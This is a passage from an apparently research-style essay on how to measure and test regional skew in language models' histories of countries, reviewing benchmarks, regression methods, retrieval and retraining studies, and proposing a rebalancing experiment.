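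An evaluator could also separate the effect of the question's language from that of the answer's, which the study of inventions could not do. Some prompts would ask in Swahili and request an answer in English, and others would do the reverse. If a model omits early history when it answers Swahili questions in Swahili but includes it when it answers the same questions in English, that would suggest a problem with writing in Swahili rather than a lack of knowledge.

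### What regional historians would check

Historians are most useful before they see any of the model's answers. For each region, at least two specialists would separately list the 30 events they would put in a short history of each country. The overlap between their lists gives a realistic standard for the model. If two historians of Ghana share only 16 of their 30 events, a model that shares 15 with each of them agrees with them about as much as they agree with each other.

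These lists also catch omissions that no date extractor could find. Luo and Puett noted in the South China Morning Post that ChatGPT's outline of world history left out the spread of literacy in Edo Japan and the adoption of Persian at the Delhi and Mughal courts. Both developments took generations and have no obvious year.

Afterwards, the historians would check the dates and judge the framing, without being told which model wrote each account. Ortu and colleagues had no historians on their project, which risks errors like the one in their entry on Guinea's "Cultural Revolution". The entry's title places the event in 1960, but according to its factual account, President Sékou Touré launched it in 1968.

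A panel of three language models scores the benchmark's answers. In a comparison with five human judges, the panel matched the human majority on 86.2% of the answers and agreed with that majority more closely than the judges agreed with one another. But the comparison covered only 30 answers, fewer than one for each of the benchmark's 45 countries and regions, so it cannot show whether the panel works equally well for different countries, such as Guinea and Germany.

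### Measuring inheritance with a slope

The evaluator can next ask whether countries that get more attention in a source also get more in a model's answers, and whether the differences have grown. A regression fits a line through the data for all 193 countries:

log(output share) = a + b × log(source share)

Here a country's output share is its share of all events in answers to open prompts, and its source share is its share of all events in the source. National histories of fixed length cannot be used to measure output share, because every country would have the same share.

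The slope, b, is the important number. If it is 1, the model copies the proportions in the source. Above 1, it amplifies the differences between countries, and below 1 it reduces them. Suppose that the source mentions Europe 10 times for every mention of Africa, and the model mentions Europe 15 times for every mention of Africa. Then

b = log 15 / log 10 ≈ 1.18

The next table shows how different slopes would change three ratios in the source.

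| Slope | 2 to 1 becomes | 10 to 1 becomes | 100 to 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 1.18 | 2.3 to 1 | 15 to 1 | about 225 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 to 1 | 32 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |

A slope slightly above 1 barely affects countries with similar coverage but severely reduces the share of the least covered ones.

Earlier research on amplification mostly subtracted one share from another. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), a study of automatic image labelling, gives the example of cooking, where women's share rises from 66% in the training data to 84% in the predictions, an increase of 18 points. *How far can bias go?* (2024) uses the same subtraction to compare women's share of occupations in the pretraining data and the output of the open model OLMo. Subtraction makes the change from 10:1 to 15:1 look small, because Europe's share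 of the two continents' mentions rises only from 90.9% to 93.8%. It works well for two groups of similar size. The slope is better for countries, because a small country could lose most of its coverage without its share falling by one point.

Comparing only two continents can't distinguish between two explanations of the result. A slope of 1.18 would turn a 10 to 1 ratio into 15 to 1, but so would copying proportions exactly and then mentioning every African country a third less often. With 193 countries, the evaluator can separate these explanations by adding a term for each continent. The slope then shows how the model treats thinly covered countries everywhere, and the African term shows whether Malawi gets less attention than an equally covered country elsewhere.

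Many countries may never appear in answers to open prompts, and a regression on the logarithm of counts cannot include them because zero has no logarithm. If they are left out, the only thinly covered countries that remain are those that happened to appear, which makes the slope too low and can disguise amplification. A Poisson regression can include the zeros because it works with counts directly.

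Errors in measuring the source also lower the estimated slope. If a fifth of the variation in the measured source shares is random error, a true slope of 1.18 would appear as 0.94, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model had reduced the skew.

The source and the output must also cover the same kind of material. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) examines how mismatches between training data and prompts can contribute to apparent bias amplification in image models. Comparing a model's account of the Middle Ages with all of Wikipedia, including its biographies of footballers, would create a similar mismatch. The evaluator should count only historical text and use the same extractor for the source and the output.

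Even if the match were perfect, the evaluator would still have to decide which source to compare the model with. Wikipedia made up about 3% of the weighted training mix for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, according to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025). A slope calculated from Wikipedia alone therefore reflects only a small part of that model's training data. For models with a public training corpus, the evaluator could calculate one slope for Wikipedia and another for the whole corpus.

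The closest published precedent, *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023), examined which countries' names models predict too rarely, not how models write those countries' histories. According to *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026), the study gave models openings such as "I live in" and compared the probability of each country's name with that country's share of the world's English speakers. If 4% of English speakers lived in a country and the model gave it a probability of 1%, the model would underpredict it by a factor of four. The underpredicted countries tended to be ones the training corpus rarely mentioned.

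Li and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing between the number of documents mentioning a culture and the number of its items the model had memorised. But a correlation cannot show whether a model amplifies differences in coverage, because it measures how consistently two quantities rise together, not how steeply, and can be perfect whether the slope is 0.5 or 1.5.

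An evaluator should not assume that models amplify the bias in their training data. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) found that gender associations in GPT-2, an early model, were stronger in its internal representations than in its training data, but that its generated text was slightly less biased than the data.

### When a slope is not evidence of inheritance

Inheritance would produce a slope of 1, but other causes can too. Rich countries have more universities, archives, publishers and people with time to edit an encyclopedia. Suppose a country with ten times the wealth gets ten times as much space in Wikipedia and, separately, ten times as much in books and newspapers. A model trained only on the books and newspapers would still have a slope of 1 against Wikipedia. Historical scholarship could have the same effect, because Wikipedia's editors and other writers rely on the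 same research.

Almeida and colleagues' study of recent events shows how closely these factors can be correlated. Models did better on countries with larger economies. Wikipedia's yearly summaries listed many times more events than average for the United States and the United Kingdom, while most African countries were in the bottom two groups by number of events. Nobody could tell from such data alone whether the models' pattern came from Wikipedia, wealth or something that follows from both.

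Adding national income and the number of published histories to the regression would help, but it could also make the slope less precise. If income and Wikipedia coverage have a correlation of 0.9, including both makes the margin of error on the slope about 2.3 times as wide. The most informative countries would be those where income and coverage diverge, such as a poor country with an unusually active group of Wikipedia editors. If models write more about that country than its income and published histories predict, inheritance from Wikipedia becomes more plausible, though the same editors may also have written about it elsewhere on the web.

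Comparing periods within one country rules out some of these causes. The evaluator can use the national histories to regress each century's share of a country's events on its share in the source. France's wealth cannot explain why a model stresses the 1790s over the 1690s, but the amount of scholarship could, since historians have written a great deal about the Revolution.

Changing how much text a model reads about each country, then asking it the same questions, would test whether the amount of text causes regional skew, which a regression cannot settle. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a set of open models, ran a similar experiment on gender by repeating part of pretraining with the gender of pronouns swapped in the text. On a test of stereotypes about occupations, the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other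 one. Since nothing else in the training had changed, the swap must have caused the shift.

### How averages can reverse a ranking

An evaluator who has scores for many countries must still decide how to combine them. This choice matters for HistoricalMisinfo because its 500 events are very unevenly distributed. China has 100, Russia and the Soviet Union 76, Germany 75, Japan 50, Guinea 50, North Korea 40 and the Philippines 30. These seven account for 84.2% of the events, and the other 38 countries and regions account for the rest.

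Ortu and colleagues measured how often models failed to give an answer closer to the factual account than to a politically distorted one. The table groups their published results by continent, with Russia counted as European. Averaging by event gives each event equal weight, while averaging by country gives Estonia's three events the same total weight as Germany's 75.

| Continent | Countries or regions | Events | Failure rate, averaged by event | Failure rate, averaged by country |
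|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2 | 51 | 38.1% | 30.1% |
| Asia | 20 | 249 | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| Europe | 12 | 177 | 13.4% | 21.4% |
| Americas | 11 | 23 | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| Oceania | 0 | 0 | | |
| All | 45 | 500 | 17.8% | 15.2% |

Models do better on Europe than on Asia when each event counts equally, but worse when each country does. The result reverses because Germany and Russia, with failure rates of 11% to 12%, supply 151 of the 177 European events, while Estonia, Croatia and Poland, with rates of 29% to 49%, supply only eight between them.

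Neither average is reliable here. The first mostly reflects two European countries, and the second depends on a few events in each of the others. Asking the same number of questions about every country, as the national prompts would, makes the two averages equal. The choice of reference distribution determines whether countries should count equally in a continental total or in proportion to their populations.

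The African result is especially unreliable. Fifty of the 51 African events are from Guinea, which Ortu and colleagues included as an example of a country with limited documentation. Models may well find such countries harder, but a country picked for its thin documentation cannot represent a continent of 54 states. Only two of the benchmark's events predate 1800, and 55% date from the Cold War. The benchmark was designed to test how models handle modern propaganda, and it can show a good deal about that but very little about whether they know African history.

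Other benchmarks have similar problems. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) uses 109 historical events with viewpoints from only the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China, and acknowledges that this leaves the Korean War without a Korean perspective. In ListQA, North America accounts for 78% of the questions. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran recalculated their scores without the North American questions, but Europe and Asia then accounted for about 70% of the rest.

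### Continents with only a few states

Even a balanced test will give less precise estimates for some continents than others, because South America has only 12 UN member states and Oceania has 14. The table shows approximate 95% margins of error for a continent's average share of events before 1500, assuming the share typically varies by 15 percentage points between countries on the same continent.

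| Continent | States | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | ±4 points |
| Asia | 47 | ±4 points |
| Europe | 43 | ±5 points |
| North America, including the Caribbean | 23 | ±6 points |
| Oceania | 14 | ±9 points |
| South America | 12 | ±10 points |

An 8-point difference between Africa and Europe would be fairly convincing evidence of skew, but the same difference between Europe and South America could easily be chance. Asking more questions about each country would hardly help. If repeated answers about one country vary by 10 points, raising the number of answers per country from five to 100 would reduce South America's margin of error only from about 9.9 points to 9.6.

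The 12 states are all of South America, not a sample of it, so there is nothing to estimate if the claim is only that this model's histories of them start later than its histories of Europe. But an evaluator usually wants to say that the region has something to do with the difference, and then needs to know whether 12 states could differ this much by chance. A permutation test shuffles the continent labels among the 193 states thousands of times and counts how often a random group of 12 differs from the rest by as much as South America does.

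The uncertainty is probably larger than either method estimates, because neighbouring states share much of their past. Colombia, Venezuela and Ecuador were all part of Gran Colombia in the 1820s, and a model that starts one of their histories with Simón Bolívar will probably start the others with him too. If the 12 states formed four groups of three with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they would give only as much information as six independent states.

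### Hidden information about the user's location

Chatbots often receive information that the user did not type, such as the user's country. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, tested whether knowing the user's country affects answers to prompts unrelated to location. They gave five models creative writing prompts and general requests, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and added each of 193 countries as the user's location. When Qwen3-8B received Kiribati as the location, it wrote that time is a tide in Kiribati.

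The researchers put the location in a user profile at the start of the prompt, in the developer's hidden instructions, or in both. The next table shows how often the answers to general requests mentioned the country. With no location given, the rate was at most 0.04% for every model.

| Model | User profile | Hidden instructions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 22.3% | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
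| Qwen3-8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

None of the requests was designed to test history, but a question about the world's most important events leaves as much room for local references as a question about time. An evaluator in California might therefore record too many American events and attribute them to the training data. The error would be larger for prompts that ask for fewer events. If a hidden location led the model to replace one event with an American one in 20% of the answers, the American share would rise by one percentage point for lists of 20 events and by 20 points for questions that ask for a single event.

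Averaged across the three methods, countries in Oceania appeared more often than those of any other continent in all five models, while Asian countries appeared less often than average. Evaluators in Fiji and Japan could therefore get different amounts of contamination from the same chatbot.

Replacing the country with "Unknown" still raised the rate in Llama 3.1-8B from 0.04% to between 0.5% and 2.9%. Some of this increase may be an artefact, since the model sometimes treated the word as a place and wrote about "Unknown locals". Leaving the field out is safer.

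An evaluator can test the model itself by sending questions through the developer's programming interface, with no profile, stored memory or extra instructions, and saving the complete prompt with each answer. Guey and colleagues sent their questions this way, without accompanying instructions. Most people, however, use chatbots that add such information to the prompt. A second set of runs with users placed in, say, Nairobi, Lima, Paris and Jakarta would show whether the history people receive depends on where they ask.

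## Does correcting the sources correct the answers?

Researchers have tested whether changing a model's sources changes its answers, but mainly on news, trivia and everyday culture. None of the experiments below changed the historical text a model learned from and then compared the national histories it wrote, so they offer only indirect evidence about history.

A correction can change the facts a model has learned, the facts it includes without being asked, or the viewpoint of its answers, and it can change one without changing the others. With better sources, a model might give the right year for the battle of Adwa, where an Ethiopian army defeated an Italian invasion in 1896. But it might still leave the battle out of a short history of Ethiopia, or present it as a setback for Italy instead of a victory for Emperor Menelik II. Most of the experiments measured only one of these three changes.

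### Training without a continent

In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained small models from scratch on English-language news and varied which continents the articles came from. They kept the model design, training settings and amount of text (41.9 billion tokens) the same, so any difference between two models must come from the text or from chance variation in a single training run.

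Some of the models, with 1 billion parameters each, learned from three continents and never saw the fourth. The researchers then measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text that it did not train on:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

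Leaving any continent out of the training data raised perplexity on that continent's news and on a test set that mixed all four. Half of the models were trained on articles labeled with their web address, country and continent. The labels helped these models predict text from places in their training data, but did not prevent the rise in perplexity when a continent was missing.

Leaving out America, which here means the United States, Canada and Jamaica, did the least harm. The researchers sorted the test articles into four groups by similarity, and the largest group was 43% American and 37% European. British and Irish news, the only European news in the collection, probably replaced some of the missing American news. African news had fewer substitutes, since its articles shared few names of people, places and organisations with those from elsewhere. If history works the same way, a model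 without Canadian sources could still learn much of Canada's past from British and American ones, but a model without African sources would have no other way to learn about the kings of Oyo.

The equal amounts of training also drew on unequal amounts of distinct text. The collection has about 4 million African articles, and a sample of them averaged 243 tokens. If that average holds throughout, the African text comes to roughly a billion tokens, and training a model on it alone would have repeated each article about 40 times. Anyone who tries to give thinly documented regions an equal share of a corpus will have the same problem.

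Labels did help with a different task. The researchers wrote 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and paired each question with two countries. A model passed if its preference moved towards the right answer for both. All the models saw the country's name in the prompt, but only some had trained on labelled articles. Training with labels raised the pass rate from 6.0% to 7.8% at 1 billion parameters and from 21.4% to 24.1% at 3 billion. Size mattered far more, since the larger model without labelled training beat the smaller one by 15 percentage points.

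Mukherjee and colleagues provide the best evidence here that regional text has a causal effect, but they measured how well models predict news. A model that predicts Nigerian news well may have learned how Nigerian reporters write without learning much about what happened in Nigeria. The largest model had 3 billion parameters, a small fraction of a leading chatbot's size. The training runs were also not repeated to see how much the results vary by chance.

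### Adding local text to a finished model

Training from scratch is expensive, so developers who want a model to learn more about a region usually continue pretraining an existing one on new text. This is a weaker test of causation than training from scratch, because the model retains what it learned earlier and the new text usually differs in language as well as region.

One such study, *BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024), does include history. It tested Meta's Llama 2 before and after further training on Basque text, most of it from the web and much of it news. It used 4,756 multiple-choice questions with three options each, about half on the Basque Country and half on the wider world. The geography and history category, one of eight, has 300 local and 300 global questions. The table shows the scores in that category when the questions were in English.

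| Model size | Local, before | Local, after | Global, before | Global, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 41.3% | 43.7% | 66.7% | 55.3% |
| 13 billion | 43.3% | 53.3% | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| 70 billion | 54.3% | 58.0% | 82.3% | 74.0% |

Every model gained on Basque questions and lost on global ones. In the largest model, the gap between the two narrowed from 28 points to 16, mostly because its global score fell by 8.3 points (25 questions), while its Basque score rose by 3.7 points (11 questions). The loss is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain could be. An evaluator who reported only the gap would count this result as a success.

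The gain was much larger in other subjects. Across all eight categories, the 70-billion-parameter model improved by 13.5 points on local questions and lost 4.1 on global ones. Its score on Basque language and literature rose from 45.6% to 76.4%. Basque news and web pages may contain more about writers than about medieval Navarre. If so, a developer who wants to improve a model's answers about history would need to add text about history, not just local text.

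The language of the questions also changes the result. When Etxaniz and colleagues asked the same geography and history questions in Basque, the largest model improved by 22.7 points on local questions and by 13.4 on global ones. Much of that gain must come from understanding Basque better. Someone asking in Basque would see improvement on both kinds of question, while someone asking in English would see better answers to local questions but worse answers to global ones.

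These results are limited evidence about history because the category includes questions such as which province a village is in. The Basque case may also differ from that of Nigeria, because the Basque Country is a small European region with its own language, whereas much of the relevant text for Nigeria is already in English.

A model can also lose facts about a region while being trained on text from that region. Kunz (2025), in *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge*, compared Llama 3 8B with a version that AI Sweden had trained further on Swedish, Norwegian and Danish text. Of 1,293 questions, mostly about Swedish public figures and sport, the original answered 257 correctly in Swedish. The new version correctly answered 134 questions that the original had missed, but it missed 92 that the original had answered correctly, including where the Gothenburg half marathon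 starts. The net gain was therefore only 42 answers, although 226 had changed between right and wrong. Some of these changes may reflect differences in post-training, because Kunz compared the finished assistants.

Further training does not always cause losses. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that six models trained on newer text kept their average accuracy on 13 general tests within one percentage point of its starting level. But tests of common sense and school science would not show whether a model had lost historical knowledge, such as facts about the Hanseatic League.

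Poland has done more than most countries to build its own models, and one of its benchmarks has a section on Polish history. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that a model with 11 billion parameters scored 77% on that section and 63% across all six sections. *Evaluating Polish linguistic and cultural competency in large language models* (2025) reports that small Polish models can match much larger multilingual ones on Polish culture. Measuring how much the Polish text contributed to Bielik's history score would require putting the same questions to the model Bielik started from.

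*The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025), which used the same benchmark, helps separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Training a model on Polish examples of good answers raised its score only if the model had already been further pretrained on Polish text, and otherwise lowered it. This suggests that a developer cannot add a country's history to a model just by showing it a few thousand good answers, though the benchmark also covers grammar, vocabulary and art.

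Regional training has had mixed results in Latin America. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) found that PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, did no better than medium-sized general models on the paper's questions about Latin American culture. The paper also describes Latam-GPT, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on a further 300 billion tokens in Spanish, Portuguese and English, many of them from the region. Comparing the histories of Bolivia or Paraguay written by Latam-GPT and by the original Llama would take little effort, because both models already exist.

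For some regions there is too little text for this approach. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that continuing to train a model on a small collection of about a million tokens taught it little or nothing. Training worked much better when a language model first expanded the collection into up to 455 million tokens of varied new text, organised around the people and things it mentions and how they are connected. A developer could do the same with the few good books on the early history of Malawi. But the new text would also reflect the rewriting model's own tendencies, so a collection by Malawian historians might end up sounding like Wikipedia.

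### Giving a model something to look up

Retrieval is easier to test than training, since the same model can answer with and without the documents. Such a test shows whether better documents help, but it gives little evidence about where the original skew came from.

*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 600 news claims from 2017 to 2023, with 100 from each of six regions. Half the claims were true. The models judged each claim as true, false or unclear, first from memory and then with a tool that looked up Wikipedia articles. The study counted "unclear" as a wrong answer. The last column of the table excludes "unclear" answers and is calculated from the published totals.

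| Model | All regions | Africa | Correct when the model chose true or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% → 33% | 43% → 19% | 94% → 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% → 49% | 66% → 24% | 92% → 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% → 80% | 67% → 58% | 83% → 84% |

Access to Wikipedia lowered overall accuracy for all three models. Llama 3.3 lost nine points on African claims and no more than three on claims from any other region. But GPT-4o lost the most accuracy on European claims, and Claude lost the most on Middle Eastern claims.

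Coelho and colleagues conclude that Wikipedia widened the gap between the Global North (Europe, North America and Asia-Pacific in their grouping) and the Global South. It did so for two models, from 14 points to 29 for Claude and from 14 to 16 for Llama, but GPT-4o's gap stayed at 19.

The last column suggests that the overall fall came from the models declining to give a verdict more often. When they did give one, they were right as often as before, but GPT-4o's "unclear" answers rose from 184 to 396. Wikipedia seldom covers the claims a news agency checks, such as fabricated quotations, so historical claims would be a fairer test of an encyclopedia. The tool was also awkward to use. In one example, GPT-4o requested two nonexistent sections of the article on Vladimir Putin before it found a real one.

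When the researchers gave the models the news article that settled each claim, every model scored between 97% and 100% in every region. The regional gap almost disappeared, which suggests that the main difficulty is finding the right article.

Tests of newer chatbots had similar results. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026, based on that day's stories from six BBC services. Average accuracy was between 89% and 91% for five of the services, including those in Arabic and in French for Africa, but 79% for Hindi, on which every chatbot did worst. Accuracy was between 89% and 97% with web search and between 51% and 61% without it.

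More than 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbots found nothing relevant or found a different source with different details. One BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots found English sources that gave 10% to 12% and used that figure. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, with 3.1% of citations, narrowly ahead of the Hindustan Times at 2.5%. BBC Hindi's greater emphasis on local stories also explains part of the gap.

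Web search therefore evened out accuracy for most of the services in this test, but it failed where the search engine favored English pages. This matters for history because the best account of a Maratha campaign or a Bihari peasant movement may be in Marathi or Hindi. However, the test used multiple-choice questions about news, each with one correct answer. On one day, Suzgun and colleagues also asked the chatbots to answer in their own words, and average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%.

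More facts do not always improve writing about a place. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, with access to web search, on everyday culture in ten countries. Search raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%. When asked for the country's most popular sports team, the model chose Real Madrid from memory, but with search it correctly chose Coffee, an Addis Ababa football club.

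The researchers then had the model write stories set in each country, and nine people from that country rated how culturally informed the stories were. Neither web search nor a purpose-built library of cultural facts made a significant difference. Search may have helped slightly more than the ratings show, because it sometimes led the model to summarise its material instead of telling a story, and raters marked that down. In another test, search made the model more likely to guess a person's nationality from a stereotype. Writing a history of Ethiopia is more like writing a story than answering the quiz, because the writer has to decide what to include.

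The library was also regionally skewed. About a fifth of the entries in one source and a quarter of those in another were about the United States. A developer trying to correct a skew can easily introduce a new one.

Retrieval also affects whose accounts a model draws on. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared three search engines with four language models on 1,901 news events in nine countries. For users searching from the country in its main language, 41.3% of the news sources the search engines returned were domestic. For the language models, the domestic share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. This share was generally higher in countries with more registered websites, and it averaged above half on every system only in Brazil and Argentina.

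The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Kerche and colleagues examined the sources, not the answers. A model that builds its history of Peru from such searches will read more of what outsiders have written. A foreign newspaper can describe a Peruvian election well, but this reliance on outsiders is one way framing skew can enter an answer even when all the dates are right.

### Asking for a fairer account

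Changing the prompt is the easiest correction, but it is the weakest test of whether the sources cause the skew, because it leaves the sources unchanged. Still, if changing a few words in the prompt can shift an answer, the sources did not fully determine it.

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* tested this on history. The researchers gave models a neutral description of each of 109 events, along with two countries' accounts of it. The models had to choose one account or answer that both were right or both wrong. The researchers then added a request that the answer be "unbiased and free from reliance on stereotypes". In a separate run, they told the model to answer as a Chinese patriot. The table covers the 14 events that set the United States against China.

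| Model | US account: no instruction | US account: told to be unbiased | Chinese account: no instruction | Chinese account: told to be a patriot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 81% | 83% | 19% | 95% |
| GigaChat-Max | 71% | 67% | 14% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31% | 36% | 21% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29% | 24% | 24% | 93% |

Each model gave 42 answers, three per event. Asking the models to be unbiased changed the number of answers favouring the American account by only one or two, although Llama 4 also called both accounts correct in four more answers. Assigning a patriotic role changed almost every answer. Models can evidently give either side's account when told which one to give, but a request to be unbiased doesn't specify one. GPT-4o mini may already have treated the American account as the unbiased one.

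Labelling each account with its country also had a large effect, but in no consistent direction. GigaChat, a Russian model, went from choosing the American account 71% of the time to 14%, mostly because it began to call both accounts correct. Llama 4 chose the American account more often when the accounts were labelled.

More specific instructions may do better. When Creanga and colleagues told a model to keep the disagreement between Romanian and Turkish accounts of a battle and say who claimed what, its summary became much more neutral. That instruction describes what a fair answer looks like, which a request to be unbiased leaves the model to work out.

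For world history as a whole, the evidence is slight. Luo and Puett asked ChatGPT for different versions of its outline and kept getting one dominated by Europe from the 16th century to the 19th. A better test would compare three requests: a plain one, one for a "balanced" history, and one that defines balance, for example as a share of events for each continent in every century. Comparing the plain and specific versions would show whether the model had learned the missing events but left them out. An evaluator would also have to check the added events for accuracy, since the model might invent some to meet the quota.

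### The missing experiment

A decisive test would be to train matched models on the same historical texts, one with the original regional proportions and one with the regions rebalanced, and then have each write the history of every country.

English Wikipedia is a practical place to start. Gottesman and colleagues built an index of 10.5 million passages, which an experimenter could use to find passages about Asante in articles on British generals as well as in articles on Ghana. The experimenter could then increase or reduce those passages' share of the training text. Selecting only articles with titles such as "History of Ghana" would miss most of them.

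Suppose, for simplicity, that the collection covers only European and African history, with ten times as much text on Europe. Rebalancing it without changing the total means removing 45% of the European passages and using each African one five and a half times. If a typical European fact starts with 100 appearances and a typical African one with 10, the curve that Christoph and colleagues fitted to models trained on Wikipedia can roughly predict the effect.

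| Continent | Appearances before | Appearances after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 100 | 55 | 49% | 46% |
| Africa | 10 | 55 | 34% | 46% |

Africa would gain about 12 points and Europe would lose about 4, because a model learns less from another appearance of a fact that is already common in its training data. By this estimate, rebalancing is a good trade-off, and a better one than the Basque model's on geography and history.

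The prediction is probably too favourable because it counts a repeated passage as a new one, and a model is likely to learn less from repetition than from a second author's account of the same event. The losses would also be uneven. If an experimenter removed 45% of the European passages at random, a fact that appeared ten times would disappear in about one case in 3,000, but a fact that appeared once would disappear 45% of the time. The model would therefore lose more of the history of small towns in Slovenia than of the French Revolution.

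An experiment would need at least three versions of the training text: the original, the rebalanced one, and a control in which the experimenter removes and repeats as many passages as in the rebalanced version but chooses them regardless of region. The control matters because repeating text can affect a model whatever the text is about. An intermediate version, with three times as much European text as African, would show whether the answers change in step with the sources.

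Each version needs several training runs from different random starting points, to show how much models trained on identical text differ. This is feasible at a small scale. One of the billion-parameter models in *MAPLE* took about five days to train on a machine with four processors, so three versions with five runs each would take one such machine about two and a half months.

Models of this size cannot write a good history of any place, and training them on historical text alone does not solve this problem. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) found that even the largest models trained only on old texts correctly recalled just a modest fraction of the events before their cut-off dates. The experimenter should therefore mix the historical passages with a large amount of ordinary text, the same in every version, so that the models learn to write and only the history differs.

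A second experiment could continue training a stronger open model on either the original or the rebalanced history. That model could write full national histories, but it would already have learned the skew in its first corpus, so the experiment would probably understate the effect of the sources. If both experiments found the same effect, the small models would provide evidence that the sources cause the skew, and the stronger model would show that this matters for histories people might read. Post-training would have to be identical for every model and contain no history, or it could obscure the differences between them.

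To test the effect of viewpoint, an experimenter would change who wrote the text on Africa rather than how much of it there is, keeping the events and the number of words constant. For the 19th-century Gold Coast, the experimenter might train one model on British officers' memoirs and standard encyclopedias, and another on Ghanaian historians and works such as UNESCO's *General History of Africa*. The experimenter could also use the same two collections for retrieval, to see whether a developer can get the same improvement without retraining.

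All the models would then answer the same factual questions about every country and write the same national and world histories. Historians would judge these histories without knowing which model wrote them. The experimenter should report the change for each continent separately, because the gap between continents can narrow if the models get worse on Europe.

Different results would call for different remedies. If the rebalanced models answered more questions about Oyo and Kongo but still began their histories with the Portuguese, more text would not be enough, and developers would have to look at post-training and the wording of requests. If the early kingdoms appeared but only as trading partners of Europeans, it would matter more who wrote the sources than how much text there was. If the histories barely changed, the cause would probably lie in the ordinary text that every version shared,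 where Nigeria may be mentioned mainly in connection with oil, football and British rule.
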